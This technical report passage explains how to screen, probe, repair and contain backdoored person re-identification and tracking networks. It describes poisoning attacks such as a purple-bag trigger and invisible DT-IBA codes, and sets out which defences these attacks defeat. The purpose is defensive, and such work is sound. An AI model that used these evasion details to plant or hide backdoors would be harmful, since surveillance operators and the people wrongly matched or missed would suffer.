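Fine-tuning the whole network on clean video also changes the backbone, but video without the bag contains no examples that would directly train the network out of the backdoor. If an operator labels the boxes in their own footage but not the identities, JDE's identity loss ignores every box, so the embedding output's weights get no training. The embeddings can then change only through changes to the backbone.

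Replacing the classification layer to fine-tune on new people doesn't remove an embedding backdoor, because the network computes the embedding before that layer. Retraining the whole network on clean data is safer if the starting weights are also clean. FairMOT normally starts from weights trained on COCO, a general collection of labelled images, so a developer who retrains it must trust whoever supplied those weights.

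## Screening, repairing and containing a suspect model

An assessor can start most easily by finding out who supplied the data and weights, then use the answer to decide which later tests are worth running. After that, the assessor can screen the training images, probe the model, repair it, and limit the damage any remaining backdoor could do in use. Each step misses some of the published attacks, and researchers have tried very few defences on re-ID networks.

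### Checking where the data and weights came from

The assessor needs a list of every dataset, every set of starting weights, and everyone who could have changed them. If a trusted copy of a file exists, it takes minutes to compare cryptographic hashes, which are short codes computed from a file that change if any part of the file does. The comparison doesn't help with a new dataset, or with a publisher who planted the backdoor before release.

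Weights can also change after the check. Abbasi and colleagues describe attacks that flip a single bit of a model in memory. Some of these attacks use "high-risk" models, which behave normally until the flip. The file on disk keeps its original hash, so the operator would have to check the copy in memory. The attacker needs some way to disturb that memory, so this is probably a smaller risk for most camera networks than a poisoned dataset.

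Fine-tuning is another reason to repeat the tests. *Poison-then-Hide* (2026) presents a backdoor that fine-tuning activates in pretrained vision encoders (general networks that turn pictures into embeddings). A clean result for the downloaded weights therefore doesn't show that the fine-tuned re-ID model is clean.

### Screening the training images

Counting the images under each identity label takes almost no effort. It can catch an attack that puts hundreds of false images under Ben's label, but not DT-IBA, which spreads its images over hundreds of targets.

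A better check is whether each image resembles the others with its label. The assessor takes a re-ID network trained on other data and computes an embedding *f*(*x*) for every training image *x*. Let *c<sub>j</sub>* be the average embedding of the images labelled *j*, leaving out *x* itself. For an image labelled *y*, the gap

max<sub>*j*≠*y*</sub> cos(*f*(*x*), *c<sub>j</sub>*) − cos(*f*(*x*), *c<sub>y</sub>*)

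is positive if the image looks more like some other person than like the one on its label.

This check should work well against DT-IBA, although nobody seems to have tried it. The hidden code hardly changes how a clean network ranks Market-1501 pictures, so a picture of Ana with Ben's code and label should still lie among Ana's other pictures.

The checking network must be trained without the suspect images. Otherwise it may learn that pictures with the same code belong together, and then place Ana's altered picture near the other altered pictures in Ben's folder. Checking each half of the dataset with a network trained on the other half doesn't solve this, because DT-IBA also works with codes that were not in the training data.

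A network from elsewhere raises more false alarms, because re-ID networks are much less accurate on unfamiliar cameras. Suppose the check flags 90% of the mislabelled images and 5% of the correct ones. If the attacker has mislabelled 1% of Market-1501, the check flags 116 poisoned images and 640 clean ones, few enough for one person to review. With a million images, the clean ones alone would produce about 50,000 alarms.

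Clean-label attacks are harder to catch this way because the labels are correct. Dao and colleagues, for example, use small perturbations to give correctly labelled pictures the features of the trigger. The gap could still expose an attack such as CIBA, which is designed to move pictures away from their class, but only if the perturbation also affects the assessor's network.

The assessor can also look for objects that recur across identities. *From Detection to Correction* (2025) uses vision-language trigger detection in face recognition, where the defender has no verified clean data and doesn't know what the trigger looks like. For re-ID, a vision-language model could list the bags, hats and shoes in every crop. People usually carry the same bag for a whole walk, so a bag should appear in most of a person's pictures or in none. If an attacker painted a bag into 20% of the pictures in Market-1501,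 spread evenly across identities, it would appear in only three or four of each person's 17 or so pictures.

Objects with this pattern deserve a closer look, but many will be harmless, because people put bags down, and a bag on one hip disappears from view when they turn round. The search will miss invisible triggers, objects too small to recognise in a blurry crop, and clean-label attacks in which the pictures don't show the object.

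Sun and colleagues tested DT-IBA against a detector that looks for high-frequency artefacts, the abrupt changes between neighbouring pixels that many digital triggers leave. It was trained on clean images with simulated triggers added. The detector flagged 1.31% of the poisoned images on Market-1501 and 2.74% on DukeMTMC-reID, and wrongly flagged 0.54% and 0.13% of the clean images. At those rates, screening a Market-1501 training set with 37.5% of its images poisoned would catch about 64 of the 4,850 poisoned images and wrongly flag about 44 clean ones.

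The low false-alarm rates suggest that the threshold was strict, and a looser one might find more. A detector trained on pictures made with StegaStamp, the data-hiding system that DT-IBA adapts, might also do much better.

### Searching the model for a trigger

If screening turns up a suspicious bag, the assessor can run the test grid with it. Otherwise, the next option is to reconstruct a trigger from the model.

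Tools for image classifiers usually search once for each class. For a class *c*, they look for a single change δ that makes the model choose *c* for many unrelated pictures. *CLIP-Inspector* (2026), for example, minimises the average over pictures *x* of

−[*l<sub>c</sub>*(*x* + δ) − max<sub>*c*′≠*c*</sub> *l*<sub>*c*′</sub>(*x* + δ)],

where *l<sub>c</sub>* is the score for class *c* and no pixel may change by more than 4/255 of its range. If one such change works on most new pictures, *c* may be the attacker's target.

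*Identifying Physically Realizable Triggers for Backdoored Face Recognition Networks* adapts this search to things people can wear. The method first reconstructs a rough pattern, then compares it with a catalogue of hats, sunglasses and other accessories. An accessory of the right type and colour was among its first five suggestions for 74% of backdoored networks, compared with 56% when the researchers tried every object. After they added 101 unrelated objects to the catalogue, the figures fell to 68% and 38%.

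The same method is less useful for deciding whether a network has a backdoor. In a test with ten clean and ten backdoored networks, it flagged 94% of the backdoored ones and 50% of the clean ones. (94% of ten isn't a whole number, so the figure may be an average over several runs.) At these rates, if one network in ten had a backdoor, only about 17% of flagged networks would be backdoored. The researchers attribute the false alarms to associations the clean networks had learned by accident.

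Searching for a trigger class by class doesn't suit a deployed re-ID network, because its classification layer has been removed. If the developer kept that layer, the assessor could run 751 searches on a Market-1501 network, one per training identity, and might find a trigger such as a bag tied to one of them. These searches would not reveal an attack on someone outside the training set. They also would not find a single trigger for DT-IBA, which uses a different code for each target. Unnervik and colleagues point out that if the backdoor works for only one wearer, the search has to cover every pair of wearer and target. With 751 people, there are 563,250 pairs.

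DECREE, the method in *Detecting Backdoors in Pre-trained Encoders* (2023), doesn't need classes. It searches for a small patch that gives every image nearly the same embedding, and it detected backdoored encoders with more than 95% accuracy in most tests. The version in *Poison-then-Hide* aims for a cosine similarity of 0.99 between the embeddings of patched images, and reports a backdoor if the patch covers less than 10% of the image.

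A bag that moves every wearer's embedding to the same region would fit the pattern DECREE looks for. A 23 × 23 pixel bag covers about 6.5% of a 128 × 64 pixel crop. But even a clean re-ID network might give people similar embeddings if the same patch covers their clothes, so the assessor would first have to find the smallest effective patch for several clean re-ID networks. DECREE would probably miss DT-IBA, whose trigger covers the whole image. It would probably also miss any backdoor that spreads wearers' embeddings apart instead of bringing them together.

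Joint trackers need a separate check of their detection output. *Detecting Backdoors in Object Detection via Pre-NMS Prediction Distribution Shift* (2026) notes that defences for classifiers assume one label per picture, while a detector produces many boxes. ODSCAN, a trigger search designed for detectors, fails unless the attack makes the detector mistake one particular class of object for another. A pedestrian tracker has only one class, so this kind of search is of little use. Another method, MIA, works only on detectors that first propose regions and then classify them, which JDE and FairMOT don't do. For these trackers, it is more practical to film people with and without the suspected trigger object.

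### Comparing two models by translating their embeddings

Unnervik and colleagues designed model pairing for networks that output embeddings. Two networks process the same picture, and strong disagreement suggests that the picture has activated a backdoor in at least one of them. Model pairing needs only the embeddings, while eight of the ten earlier detection methods that Unnervik and colleagues review need access to the model's internals. They list no open-set evaluation for any of the ten.

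Embeddings from different networks aren't directly comparable, because each network arranges people in its own way and the vectors may differ in length. A single linear layer translates the first network's embedding *e*₁ into the second network's space:

*e*₁′ = *We*₁ + *c*.

Training adjusts *W* and *c* so that *e*₁′ points in nearly the same direction as *e*₂, the second network's embedding of the same picture. Training needs no identity labels. For faces, about 13,000 pictures and a few seconds on one graphics card were enough. The agreement score is cos(*e*₁′, *e*₂).

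Suppose Ana carries the bag and only the first network has the backdoor. That network moves her embedding to Ben's region, and the translated embedding lands in the corresponding region of the second network's space. The second network still places her near her own pictures, so the score falls. Ben doesn't have to be in the gallery, and the method should also work for evasion, because any large movement in one network lowers the score.

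Unnervik and colleagues tested backdoors that made one person match one chosen victim when a digital pattern was added to that person's face. The large trigger was a checkerboard and the small one was a square. They backdoored the FaceNet network and also used InsightFace, an untampered network of another design. The table shows the percentage of triggered pictures that each pair of networks missed when its threshold allowed false alarms on 1% or 5% of ordinary pictures.

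| Reference network | Translated network | Large trigger: 1% | Large trigger: 5% | Small trigger: 1% | Small trigger: 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoored FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 31.17 | 1.99 | 12.24 | 3.61 |
| Backdoored FaceNet | Clean FaceNet | 0.56 | 0.00 | 11.10 | 4.22 |
| Backdoored FaceNet | InsightFace | 36.63 | 1.93 | 33.16 | 4.88 |
| Clean FaceNet | Backdoored FaceNet | 1.54 | 0.00 | 13.21 | 4.43 |
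| InsightFace | Backdoored FaceNet | 49.30 | 12.78 | 32.38 | 6.55 |

Comparing two backdoored networks can reveal an attack if their backdoors differ, as in the first row. With the large trigger, pairs of a clean and a backdoored FaceNet missed the fewest pictures. These networks share a design and most of their training images, so they probably agree closely on ordinary pictures, which makes a disagreement stand out. Choosing a second network trained on the same clean images may therefore make the comparison more sensitive, but if some of the shared images are poisoned, both networks can learn the same backdoor.

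Clean pairs, in which neither network had a backdoor, also flagged between 13.33% and 31.10% of the triggered pictures at the 5% setting. Disagreement about pictures with a bag therefore does not prove that there is a backdoor, and the assessor needs to know how often a clean pair disagrees about the same pictures. Part of this false-alarm rate may be due to a difference between datasets, because the ordinary pictures used to set the threshold came from a different dataset than the triggered ones.

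Model pairing would produce many false alarms in live use. Suppose a station has 50,000 visitors a day, with one picture of each, and 50 of them carry the trigger bag. At the 5% setting, even the worst pair in the table would catch about 44 of the 50, but it would raise nearly 2,500 false alarms. At the 1% setting, it would catch only 25 and raise about 500 false alarms. Model pairing may be more useful for auditing recorded footage, where an assessor can check whether the flagged people have an object in common.

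Nobody appears to have tested model pairing on re-ID. Two clean re-ID networks might disagree more than two face networks, because re-ID networks generalise poorly to unfamiliar cameras. Training the translation layer on unlabelled pictures from the operator's own cameras could reduce this disagreement. DT-IBA looks like a promising test case because its trigger barely affects a clean network, so a pair with one poisoned network should disagree clearly when the trigger is present.

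### Repairing the model

The most reliable repair is to retrain from clean weights on clean data, if the operator has them. Removing the suspicious images and retraining on the rest is cheaper than building a new dataset, but may leave enough poisoned images to implant the backdoor again. If the attacker poisoned 5% of Market-1501 and screening removed 90% of the poisoned images, about 65 would remain. CIBA needed only 60 poisoned images in a training set of similar size, though for a different kind of image search.

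Fine-pruning tries to repair the existing network by removing neurons that are barely active on clean images, on the assumption that the backdoor uses them, and then training the rest on clean data. Sun and colleagues pruned four layers until only 5% of their neurons remained. For DT-IBA, ASR and BA fell together, so an operator could not remove the backdoor without losing normal accuracy. Pruning also lowered both in the *DiffPhysBA* experiments, probably because the network needs many of the same neurons to recognise ordinary bags and clothes as to respond to a purple bag.

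The same repair worked much better on a face-recognition network with a simple patch trigger. In *A general approach to enhance the survivability of backdoor attacks* (2024), fine-pruning reduced the ASR from 83% to 11%, and ordinary fine-tuning reduced it to 3%. The paper suggests that the backdoor was easy to remove because the dataset had only 14 pictures per person. Re-ID datasets also have few pictures per person, so fine-tuning is worth trying. But that network classified a fixed set of 500 people, and the paper is mainly about making backdoors survive such repairs.

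Causality-inspired backdoor defence (CBD) changes how the network trains. It assumes a network learns a backdoor faster than it learns normal features. One network trains briefly to capture the backdoor, and a second then learns to share as little information as possible with the first. Sun and colleagues tried CBD against the purple bag. Each cell in the table gives the percentage without and then with the defence.

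| Network and training data | BA | ASR, edited pictures | ASR, real bag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swin, Market-1501 | 95.96 → 94.75 | 96.38 → 91.67 | 94.40 → 86.50 |
| Swin, MSMT17 | 71.05 → 65.96 | 88.58 → 86.71 | 83.20 → 80.06 |
| PCB, Market-1501 | 95.16 → 91.80 | 95.78 → 94.03 | 69.40 → 66.79 |
| PCB, MSMT17 | 68.08 → 62.33 | 87.21 → 83.20 | 82.26 → 75.06 |

The physical ASR fell by three to eight points, and in two of the four cases BA fell by more. Sun and colleagues think CBD fails because the bag resembles the features that pedestrians normally have. CBD's effect may be somewhat larger than it looks, because some of the ASR might occur without any backdoor. If a clean Swin network matched the target 60% of the time, for example, a fall in ASR from 94.40% to 86.50% would remove nearly a quarter of the backdoor's effect. Sun and colleagues don't report whether CBD makes the wearer of a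 real bag easier to find. On edited pictures, the true person's rank-10 accuracy with Swin on Market-1501 rose only from 3.86% to 4.36%.

An assessor who knows the trigger can use it to repair the model. The assessor could, for example, photograph many people with and without the bag, label all the pictures correctly, and add them to the clean training set. The triplet loss would then pull each person's pictures together whether or not they carry the bag, which is the opposite of what the model learned from the poisoned pictures. The test of the repaired model should use different people and include bags of similar colours. Nobody seems to have published a re-ID experiment on this repair.

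*InverTune* (2025) describes a related repair for CLIP, a network that places pictures and captions in the same embedding space. The method reconstructs a trigger, usually within a few hundred steps, then finds and adjusts the parts of the network that respond to it. It can reconstruct triggers spread over the whole image as well as patches, so it might be relevant to invisible triggers in re-ID.

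After any repair, the operator should recompute the gallery embeddings and restart the tracks. Old embeddings may still contain the backdoor's effect and may not be comparable with the repaired network's. *BankTweak* caused identity switches through embeddings that remained in a tracker's memory after the attack had stopped. The operator can recompute the gallery only if the system kept the images. False links that the system has already recorded between sightings will remain until someone finds and deletes them.

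### Why the published defence results are weak evidence

Some defences alter each picture before the network processes it. Februus finds the region with the most influence on the output and fills it with generated content. DT-IBA still reached an ASR of 93.75% on Market-1501 against this defence, as expected, because Februus removes local patches and DT-IBA's trigger covers every pixel. The most influential regions in the triggered pictures were people's bodies and clothes, much as in clean pictures. Februus might work better when the trigger is a bag, but removing bags and distinctive clothes from everyone's pictures would also remove information that re-ID needs.

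Sun and colleagues chose and ran the defence tests for both of their own attacks. Most of the defences were designed for image classifiers, and versions adapted to re-ID may do better. An attacker who knows which defence an operator uses may adapt to it, so Abbasi and colleagues recommend testing defences against adaptive attackers. Zhang and Lang report that their 2026 attack on trackers withstood several defences, but their abstract neither names the defences nor gives any results.

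### Adding a second network in use

A second re-ID network can limit the damage from a backdoor that nobody has found. Accepting a match only if both networks agree protects against impersonation, while accepting a match from either protects against evasion. Suppose each network finds the right person 90% of the time and their errors are independent. Requiring agreement lowers that rate to 81%, and accepting either raises it to 99% but lets in the false matches of both. Accepting either is reasonable when an operator reviews the results, but automatic links between cameras are safer if both networks must agree.

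The operator could keep most of a joint tracker's speed by running the second network only when someone moves between cameras or reappears after an occlusion.

The second network is useful only if it doesn't have the same backdoor. Suppose a company trains network 1 on 10,000 of its own pictures and network 2 on 15,000 pictures from elsewhere. It adds the same 5,000 purchased pictures to both sets, and an attacker has altered 1,000 of those. The altered pictures show various people with a purple bag, and all these pictures are labelled as Ben, an employee who is also in the gallery. The poisoning rate is 6.7% for network 1 and 5% for network 2.

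Assume cameras see the bag in 70% of sightings. When it is visible, network 1 matches the wearer to Ben 90% of the time and network 2 does so 80% of the time. When it isn't, false matches are rare enough to ignore. For comparison, suppose a version of network 2 trained without the purchased pictures falsely matches the wearer to Ben 2% of the time.

| Training data of network 2 | Network 1 matches Ben | Network 2 matches Ben | Both match Ben |
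|---|---|---|---|
| Entirely separate | 63% | 2% | 1.3% |
| Includes the purchased pictures | 63% | 56% | 50% |

The false match now passes both networks half the time, even though only a quarter of network 2's training pictures are shared. If the networks failed independently, the rate would be 35% (63% × 56%). The actual rate is higher because both networks fail on the same sightings, those in which the bag is visible. An operator who had tested both networks only on clean pictures, and found a 2% false-match rate for each, might have expected them to fail together 0.04% of the time.

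Model pairing might not detect this either. Both networks place the wearer near Ben, and the translation layer has learned to align Ben's region in one space with his region in the other, so the agreement score could stay high.

JDE and FairMOT were trained on the same six-dataset mixture in their papers, so one is a poor check on the other even though they look like independent trackers. Two networks can also inherit a backdoor from the same pretrained weights, even if they share no later training images. The operator therefore needs the list of sources from the first step to choose a suitable partner model.

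### Other limits on the damage

Digitally signing the video inside the camera would let the system reject the altered frames that DT-IBA needs. Recompressing the video is weaker protection, because Sun and colleagues chose StegaStamp partly for its robustness. Neither measure stops an attack whose trigger is a real object, such as a bag the person carries.

Travel-time limits work against both kinds of trigger and need only the time and place of each sighting. The operator should set these limits from real journeys, since a limit based on average walking speed would reject people who run or cycle. Motion checks within one camera are easier to manipulate, because Wang and colleagues transferred identities just by changing how the attacker walked.

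A person should review any match that could lead to someone being stopped, accused or refused entry. The reviewer should see the original pictures, not just a similarity score, and should compare faces, build and clothing without relying on a bag that appears in both. Reviewing every match isn't practical, because at 30 seconds each, the 2,500 daily false alarms in the station example would take about 21 hours.

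Human review also misses evasion, because reviewers only see the matches that the system makes. The operator can test for evasion by asking staff to walk past the cameras with and without various bags, hats and coats, then using the system to search for each person. Repeating this test after every model update would also catch a backdoor that fine-tuning has activated, if one of the objects is similar enough to the trigger.
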